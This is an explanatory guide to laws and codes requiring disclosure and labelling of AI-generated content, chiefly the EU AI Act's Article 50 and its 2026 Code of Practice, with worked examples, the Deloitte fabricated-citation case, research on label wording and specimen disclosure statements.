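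The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, explains how to mark AI-generated content. No single technique is reliable enough for most content that circulates online, so companies that sign the code both attach digitally signed metadata to the file and put an invisible watermark in the content itself. Plain text in a chat window can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough there. Current watermarking methods don't work well on text of fewer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, so the code doesn't require a watermark on text that short, and many replies from an airline's chatbot will carry no mark.

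An airline that counts as a provider can rely on marks added by its model supplier, but it remains responsible if they are missing. It should ask which marks the supplier adds and test whether they are still there after the airline's own filtering and formatting.

### Deepfakes

The duty to label deepfakes falls on the deployer, and an invisible mark doesn't satisfy it. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly enough to include a realistic but invented person. The duty applies even if the deployer didn't intend to deceive anyone.

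An AI avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff is therefore a deepfake. An AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it is also counts as one, and this presumably includes a picture of an airline seat with more legroom than it really has. Labelling such a picture wouldn't make it lawful if it misled customers about what they were buying. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower needs no label, because nobody would believe it was real.

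Deepfakes in films, satire and other evidently creative works must be disclosed, but the disclosure can take a form that doesn't spoil the work. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that there is no detailed guidance on what such a disclosure should look like. This lighter rule doesn't cover adverts that mainly show what a product does. A company that commissions an advert and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI is not the deployer, so it doesn't have to label the advert.

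### Published text on matters of public interest

A deployer must also label AI-generated or AI-altered text that it publishes to inform the public about matters of public interest, which include politics, public services, health, consumer safety and the economy. The rule covers a meteorological institute's AI-written storm warning on social media and an AI-altered report for a listed company's investors. It doesn't cover private letters or internal newsletters, because they aren't published. Ordinary product descriptions are also exempt, unless they make claims about matters such as health or sustainability.

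The deployer can leave out the label if a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing the text, and either somebody with relevant knowledge has reviewed it or an editor has had real control over it. The review must at least check the facts, and a second AI system can't do it. The deployer should publish the name and contact details of whoever is responsible. The exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the reviewer has approved the text.

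This exception has a weakness, because readers can't see whether the review took place. A publisher that skims its AI articles can leave out the label just as one that checks every fact can, and only an investigation or a leak would expose the skimming. Deepfakes have no such exception, so a realistic AI-generated photograph needs a label even if an employee has checked it carefully.

Article 50 also requires deployers to tell people when software infers their emotions from biometric data or uses that data to sort them into categories such as age groups. For example, a call centre that analysed callers' voices for signs of anger would have to tell the callers.

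### Dates, fines and enforcement

All these duties began on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus gave providers of systems on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks (Faegre Drinker, 2026). That period has ended. The delay did not apply to chatbot notices or visible labels.

Deployers don't have to label deepfakes they made, or text they published, before 2 August. But if a council generated an article in July and published it in September without a proper review, the article needs a label.

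The maximum fine for breaking any of these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an airline with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. Under the Act, each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

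National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. The Commission approved the content of its guidelines on 20 July, and by early November the official download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), offered them in the EU's other languages. The Commission's updates that month mentioned no fines under Article 50, though national authorities may have opened cases without announcing them.

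### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU published the final Code of Practice on 10 June 2026. One section covers machine-readable marks and the other covers labels on deepfakes and public-interest text. In the second, deployers commit to label this content, set up internal processes for doing so, disclose deepfakes in creative works appropriately, and have proper human review if they rely on the human-review exception.

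The main element of the label Bontcheva and colleagues describe is the capital letters "AI", unless national law requires another language. Readers must be able to recognise the label immediately, without clicking on anything, and it must stay visible long enough for them to notice it. It should normally be part of the content. Audio that can't carry a visible label begins with a short spoken notice, in the same language as the recording or in English.

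The EU offers a free icon that meets the design rules, but a deployer can use an equivalent label. According to Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which reproduces the Commission's advice, the icon must still be visible when people download or share the content. In user tests, the icon worked better with a few words beside it, such as "modified". Using the icon doesn't prove that a deployer has complied with the law.

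*European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) reports that signatories commit to having suitable policies for human review and someone with editorial responsibility. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other deployers would do well to keep a short record for each item, with the AI draft, the published version, the reviewer's name, the date and the sources checked. Without one, an organisation may struggle to prove a year later that anyone reviewed the text properly.

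The code is voluntary, and an organisation has to sign a whole section or none of it. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate, so authorities will mainly check whether signatories keep their commitments. They may also count this in a signatory's favour when setting a fine. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) warns that organisations that don't sign may have to compare their own measures with the code's and answer more requests for information. Under the code's own terms, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

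By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least one section of the code, according to the European Commission (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the section on marks. Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council signed both sections. A deployer that regularly publishes AI-generated video has good reason to sign the section on labels. A deployer that only runs a chatbot gains little from that section, because the code doesn't cover the duty to tell people they are talking to AI.

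### How other laws differ

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require more of online platforms than the EU's AI Act does. Companies that offer AI generation must add visible labels to content that could confuse the public, and hidden labels to the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for hidden labels and tell users when content is, or appears to be, AI-generated. The AI Act only encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels added by others, although the EU's Digital Services Act has separate rules for the largest platforms.

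South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Businesses that offer generative AI products or services must tell users in advance that they use AI and must label the output. The duties resemble the EU's, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

US states have mostly chosen narrower rules. Since January 2025, California has required clinics and other health providers to include a notice in AI-generated messages about a patient's health, along with instructions for reaching a person. The notice isn't required if a licensed health professional has read and reviewed the message. The law excludes administrative matters, so it doesn't cover an assistant that only books appointments.

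Another California law, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must repeat the disclosure at least every three hours. Users harmed by a violation can sue, so they don't have to wait for a busy regulator to enforce the law.

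Utah requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI when a customer clearly asks whether she is dealing with a person. In high-risk interactions, members of licensed professions, such as doctors, must disclose it without being asked. The general rule helps only customers who are already suspicious, and the people who believed that Sam was human had no reason to ask. State laws can change quickly, so a deployer should check the current text. Utah narrowed its rule for professionals in 2025, a year after the original law took effect.

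| Trigger | Who must tell | Form | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: a person interacts directly with AI | Provider, in the Act's sense | Clear notice by the start | The use of AI is obvious |
| EU: AI generates text, images, audio or video | Provider, in the Act's sense | Machine-readable mark and a way to detect it | Standard editing or minor changes |
| EU: deepfake | Deployer | Visible or audible label | Creative works may use a less intrusive label |
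| EU: published text on a matter of public interest | Deployer | Visible label | Human review and editorial responsibility |
| China: AI-generated content that could confuse the public | AI services, platforms and the users who post it | Visible and hidden labels | A user can ask for a copy without the visible label and take responsibility for labelling it |
| South Korea: generative AI product or service | Business offering it | Advance notice and a label on the output | The use of AI is obvious |
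| California: AI-generated message about a patient's health | Health provider | Notice and a way to reach a person | A licensed professional has reviewed it |
| California: companion chatbot that could pass for human | Operator | Clear notice, with reminders for children | Customer-service bots |
| Utah: customer asks whether she is dealing with AI | Business using it | Disclosure when asked | The customer doesn't clearly ask |

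### An airline chatbot

An airline in the EU that builds its own refund chatbot on a model bought from another company is the provider under the Act, so it must tell users they are dealing with AI. It can't argue that this is obvious, because anyone might use its website. The chat could open with "You are chatting with our AI system, not a member of staff." The chatbot should repeat this if a passenger asks or starts to make a complaint. If a clerk takes over partway through, the chat window should show which messages came from the clerk and which from the chatbot.

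The airline also has to make sure longer replies carry a watermark. It doesn't need a public-interest label on each answer, because a reply to one passenger isn't published. The opening notice would also satisfy Utah's rule, as long as the chatbot answers honestly when someone asks whether it is an AI.

### A bank letter that staff have checked

Suppose a bank's AI drafts a letter telling a customer what it would cost to repay her mortgage early. A clerk checks the figures against the contract, corrects one and sends the letter under her own name. Article 50 doesn't require a notice that AI drafted the letter, because the customer is corresponding with the clerk and a private letter isn't published text. The drafting software's provider must still put a machine-readable mark on the draft, but the customer may never notice it.

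The check may be only a formality, for example if the software sends each letter automatically unless a clerk stops it within an hour. The letter should then open with a line such as "Our AI system wrote and sent this letter," because the European Commission warns that the mere possibility of human intervention doesn't remove the duty to disclose. A letter that refuses a loan because of an AI credit score may need a further notice under the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which have their own timetable.

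### A council news item written by AI

A town council uses AI to turn its meeting minutes into news items for its website. An item about a decision to close a library concerns public services, so it needs a label if the council publishes it without a proper review. The council could put "AI" and the words "generated from the council's minutes" directly above the text.

The council can omit the label if it takes editorial responsibility for the item and an officer who knows the subject checks it against the minutes. If the officer only corrects punctuation, the label has to stay. It also has to go back on if the web team later asks AI to rewrite the approved item in 100 words and nobody checks the new version. The guidelines list a reviewed AI translation among the texts that need no label, which suggests that an unreviewed translation needs one.

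If the council illustrates the item with a realistic AI-generated picture of residents protesting outside the library, the picture needs its own label, even if the officer has approved the whole page.

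## Saying how much of the content is AI-generated

The label "AI" suits a news item that a council's software wrote from the minutes, but it would mislead most residents if an officer wrote the item and AI only tidied her sentences. *Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026), a summary of research on labels, reports that people who see "AI-generated" often assume AI produced the whole thing.

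### Real photographs that were "Made with AI"

In May 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began marking images "Made with AI". Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on a picture of a basketball game he had taken on film 40 years earlier. He suspected that Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it, according to a Verge report quoted in APH Networks' *Instagram's 'Made with AI' label swapped out for 'AI info'*.

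Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* explains that Meta relied on "industry standard" signals to decide which images to label. Meta acknowledged in a Partnership on AI case study, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, that even a minor AI edit could trigger the label. In July 2024, Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info", which people can click for details.

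The new label is less likely to be false because it is less specific. But it can appear on a retouched photograph or a completely AI-generated one, and users can't tell which they are looking at without clicking.

For adverts, Meta tries to separate important uses of AI from trivial ones. It says it labels images that its own AI tools created or significantly edited. If those tools add a photorealistic person, the label appears beside the word "Sponsored" and not in a menu (Meta, 2025). The August 2026 framework from IAB, an advertising industry body, also considers the effect of AI, and calls for disclosure when it materially affects authenticity or identity (The Desk, *IAB updates AI disclosure guidance as regulators tighten rules*, 2026). This is sensible, because a face swap that changes 2% of a picture may affect its authenticity more than a brighter sky that changes half of it.

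### Deloitte's footnotes

In December 2024 an Australian government department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review a computer system that enforces the conditions for welfare payments. The department agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse the system's code. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. In August the Australian Financial Review asked about footnotes citing academic works that did not seem to exist.

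Deloitte's staff had also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and complete the citations. Deloitte explained this in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The report cited two books that their supposed author had never written. It also cited a real article under a false title.

The department that had hired Deloitte objected that nobody had told it AI caused the errors. It asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11, partly because the firm had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use, according to letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Deloitte agreed to refund part of the A$440,000 contract (Willison, 2025, *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI*).

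A yes-or-no label wouldn't have helped. "We used AI for this report" would have been true in July, but the department would have taken it to mean the code analysis it had already approved. A percentage could have been worse, because the footnotes and one case summary were probably a small part of the report, and "AI wrote 2% of the text" would have sounded reassuring.

The corrected report of September 2025 names the approved tool in its methodology but not the tools behind the false citations, according to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. Anyone who had relied on the July version needed to know which parts of it involved AI. Deloitte told officials that it had used no AI to review the faulty report, and could argue on that basis that the new version didn't need to mention those tools. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published another corrected version in February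 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

### What a statement of extent can describe

| The statement describes | Example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text | "AI wrote 75% of this letter." | Very little, since a mistake could be in any sentence |
| Stage of the work | "AI translated this notice." | Look for the mistakes typical of that stage |
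| Human check | "A clerk compared the charge with your contract." | Rely more on the charge, and check the rest |
| Who answers for errors | "The bank will honour this figure." | Rely on the figure, and hold the bank to it if it is wrong |

The stage at which AI was used matters because each stage has its own typical faults. Research done with AI may include invented sources, AI editing can change the meaning of a correct sentence, and an AI translation may lose the word "not". In written advice to the EU, Miotto and Helberger cite studies in which people wanted to know whether an image was fully or partly AI-generated, how AI had altered it and whether a person had overseen the work.

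Saying specifically what a person checked is usually even more useful, because it tells readers which facts they don't need to check themselves. A promise to honour a figure can make checking unnecessary if money can correct the mistake, but it would do little for a patient who had taken the wrong dose.

A percentage is the least useful description and the hardest to define. Suppose the bank's AI software takes ten seconds to draft a 200-word letter about early repayment, containing five figures. The clerk then spends 12 minutes on the letter, checking all five figures and rewriting 50 words, including one wrong figure.

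| Way of measuring | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Words left from the AI's draft | 150 of 200, or 75% |
| Figures left from the AI's draft | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| Working time | 10 seconds of 12 minutes 10 seconds, or 1% |
| AI-written figures that nobody checked | 0 of 5, or 0% |

The bank could truthfully print any of these numbers, but only the last one helps the customer decide whether to trust the letter. Translation raises the same difficulty, because an AI that translates a nurse's notice writes every word but takes all the facts from her.

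The customer can't verify the number either, because she sees only the finished letter. The bank can compare the letter with the draft its software saved. But if the clerk pasted in a paragraph from a chatbot on her phone, the bank would count it as the clerk's own writing.

### Existing vocabularies

IPTC, the news industry's standards body, publishes a list of *digital source types*, terms that software can write into a file's metadata. The list in IPTC (2024) includes "Created using Generative AI", "Edited using Generative AI" and "Human-edited media". The second term covers any "augmentation, correction or enhancement" with a generative model, so the same term can apply to removing a speck of dust and to adding a person to a crowd. IPTC designed the terms mainly for pictures and video but has added them to its format for news items (*NewsML-G2 v2.33 released, including support for generative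 AI*).

*Content credentials*, which follow a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, can list the tools that made a file and any later edits, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. The signature can prove who signed the record and that nobody has altered it, but not that the content is true, so Deloitte could have signed a report with false footnotes.

The EU nearly adopted a common scale. The first draft of its Code of Practice distinguished "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content, but the final version of June 2026 dropped those categories, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Part of the distinction remains in three optional icons, described in the European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content*. One is for content with no human-created elements or editorial control apart from prompting, and another is for human-made content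 that AI partly modified. An AI draft that an editor has reworked fits neither description well. The third, basic icon can include a short explanation, so it is the best choice for mixed work.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks authors to describe how they used AI rather than pick a category. They should report help with writing in the acknowledgements and AI data analysis in the methods. They can't list a chatbot as an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Newsroom policies often focus on checking AI output. The Associated Press's 2023 standards told its journalists to treat AI output as unvetted source material, which is a good rule for staff but gives readers no information about AI use in a particular article.

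| Scheme | Records | Leaves out | How readers lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPTC source types | The kind of origin or editing | How much changed, and who checked it | Software removes the metadata |
| C2PA content credentials | Tools, edits and who signed the record | Work done outside participating software, and whether the content is true | Software removes the metadata, or someone takes a screenshot |
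| EU icons | Whether AI made, modified or contributed to the content | The human check, unless the deployer adds words | Someone crops the image or copies only the text |
| Medical journals' statements | The task, in the authors' words | Anything the authors don't mention | Someone quotes or summarises the article |

Even when metadata survives, readers may never see it. Platforms turn content credentials into visible labels mainly for content made on the same platform, according to PPC Land's *AI ad labels cut click through*. CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) points out that when the metadata is gone, a fact-checker has to upload the picture to each AI company's checking tool in turn. Companies that sign the marking section of the EU's code have promised to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027.

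Text is harder to track than pictures. A document file can hold metadata, but the metadata is lost when someone pastes a paragraph into an email. A watermark in the choice of words can survive pasting but weakens as people rewrite the text.

### Why detectors can't recover the extent

According to *More Human or More AI?* (Kusters, Prajod and colleagues, 2026), software that detects AI writing remains unreliable. Some newer detectors also estimate how heavily AI has edited a text. Detectors may improve, but they work from the wording, which is poor evidence of how people and software divided the work.

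Suppose one clerk asks a chatbot what the early repayment charge is and writes the answer in a letter in her own words. Another works out the charge from the contract, writes the letter and has AI smooth the prose. A perfect detector of AI phrasing would flag only the second letter, although the second clerk is the one who properly checked the charge. A deployer that wants to describe the extent of AI use therefore has to record it during the work.

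### Experiments on wording

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared short and detailed disclosures of AI use. Each participant read 12 short news articles in three sessions. In the first session, the articles had no disclosure. In the other two, some participants saw one line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The rest saw a paragraph that listed the AI's tasks, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors. ChatGPT had edited some of the articles lightly and written most of the others.

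| Disclosure | Trust in the article, out of 15 | Articles whose source people checked | Would subscribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 31% | 50% |
| One line | 10.4 | 42% | 44% |
| Detailed | 9.9 | 46% | 28% |

Trust in the article fell significantly only when lifestyle stories carried the detailed statement. Yet 22 of the 34 people in the analysis preferred the detailed statement when they saw both versions. Eight of the 11 who preferred the one-line version suggested adding a way to get more detail, such as a link.

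The rise in checking is encouraging, because most experiments on labels measure only opinions. But people said they checked mainly because a topic interested them, and the experiment didn't test whether they checked the articles most likely to be wrong. The fall in subscriptions is also uncertain, because only 18 people saw the detailed statements and everyone saw the undisclosed articles first. For lightly edited articles, the detailed statement listed more AI work than the single line did, including suggestions for fact-checking. Readers may have reacted to those extra tasks rather than to the statement's length.

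Vague wording was also a problem. One participant doubted that their mother would understand a line describing AI as adding "an extra layer to the editing process". The researchers excluded another six people from the analysis because they had missed or skipped at least one statement, despite being told to read them.

Kusters and colleagues tested whether readers can tell if a person or AI did most of the work on a news story. They showed 32 people two stories, each in a version that ChatGPT had lightly edited and a version it had written from the headline alone. Below each version, a written statement, a menu-based chatbot or one of two timelines disclosed how AI had been used. One timeline used person and robot icons to show who had worked on the story and in what order, and the other showed the stages of production.

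Most people could tell whether a person or AI was the main author, but the design of the disclosure affected their answers. The timeline with robot icons made mostly human articles seem more AI-made than the other three designs did. The timeline of stages made mostly AI-written articles seem more human than the written statement or the chatbot did, though that effect was less certain. A robot icon for a headline may take up as much space as a person icon for the whole article. The written statement was the least effective at communicating the collaboration, and the chatbot gave the most depth but took people the longest to use.

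More detail doesn't always reduce trust. Miotto and Helberger cite a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which naming the tools or models behind an image could increase trust. The results differ enough that a deployer should test its own wording on a few dozen customers, asking what they think the AI did and what they would still check. The wording has failed if it raises trust but leaves customers with the wrong idea of what the AI did or what they need to check.

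### When "reviewed by a person" is false comfort

Deloitte's staff reviewed the AI's output but, according to the letter of 2 September, corrected some errors and missed others. Six weeks later, Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Labelling the July report "reviewed by a person" would have been accurate but would have given readers unwarranted confidence in its footnotes.

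A review is weak if the reviewer is rushed and never opens the sources, or checks a translation without knowing the original language. Timing also matters, because a team at the end of a project is likely to be short of time and to think of the remaining work as formatting. Deloitte used AI on the citations at that stage.

A weak review can even make things worse if readers stop checking for themselves. If the reviewer catches a share *r* of the mistakes and readers catch a share *c* of the rest, the number that does harm is

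mistakes × (1 − r) × (1 − c)

Suppose 50 of the bank's 1,000 letters contain a mistake. Without a review, customers check half of the letters and catch 25 of the mistakes. Now a hurried clerk reviews every letter and catches 20, or 40%. The bank labels the letters "reviewed by a person", and customers check only one in ten. They catch 3 of the remaining 30 mistakes, so 27 do harm, compared with 25 without the review. With these invented numbers, the clerk has to catch at least 45% of the mistakes for the review and label together to reduce harm.

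Outsiders can rarely tell how good a review was, and Freshfields points out that even signatories of the EU's code needn't record each review. A deployer should say who reviewed the content, what they checked, and what they checked it against. "Maria Ortiz compared all five figures with your contract" is much harder to write carelessly than "reviewed by a person", because Ortiz will object if she didn't do it.

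### Specimen statements

The names are fictional, and each statement is suitable only if it is true.

| Content | Wording | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| An airline chatbot's answer | "AI wrote this answer, and nobody has checked it. Read the refund policy or ask a member of staff." | Directly above the answer, with links to the policy and to staff |
| A bank letter that a clerk has checked | "Our software drafted this letter. I compared all five figures with your contract, and the bank will honour them." | Just above the clerk's signature |
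| A clinic's notice in Polish | "AI translated this notice from English. Anna Nowak, a nurse who speaks both languages, compared it with the original. Phone us if anything is unclear." | At the top, in Polish |
| A consultant's report | "AI analysed the code, shortened one case summary and formatted the references. Two of our staff then opened every source and confirmed that it supports the text. We are responsible for any errors." | Before the executive summary, with the tools and checkers for each task in the methodology |

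EU law may not require a statement on the letter if the clerk's check was genuine, but the statement would still be useful to the customer. Published text that does need a label should have it near the headline or byline. A footer is too late, according to a practitioner's guide quoted in PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline*.

The consultant should also tell the client about each use of AI beforehand, so the client can refuse it or ask for a stronger check. If the clinic can't find anyone to check the Polish notice, it should replace the second sentence with "Nobody has checked the translation." That gives a patient a good reason to phone before she changes the dose of her heart tablets.
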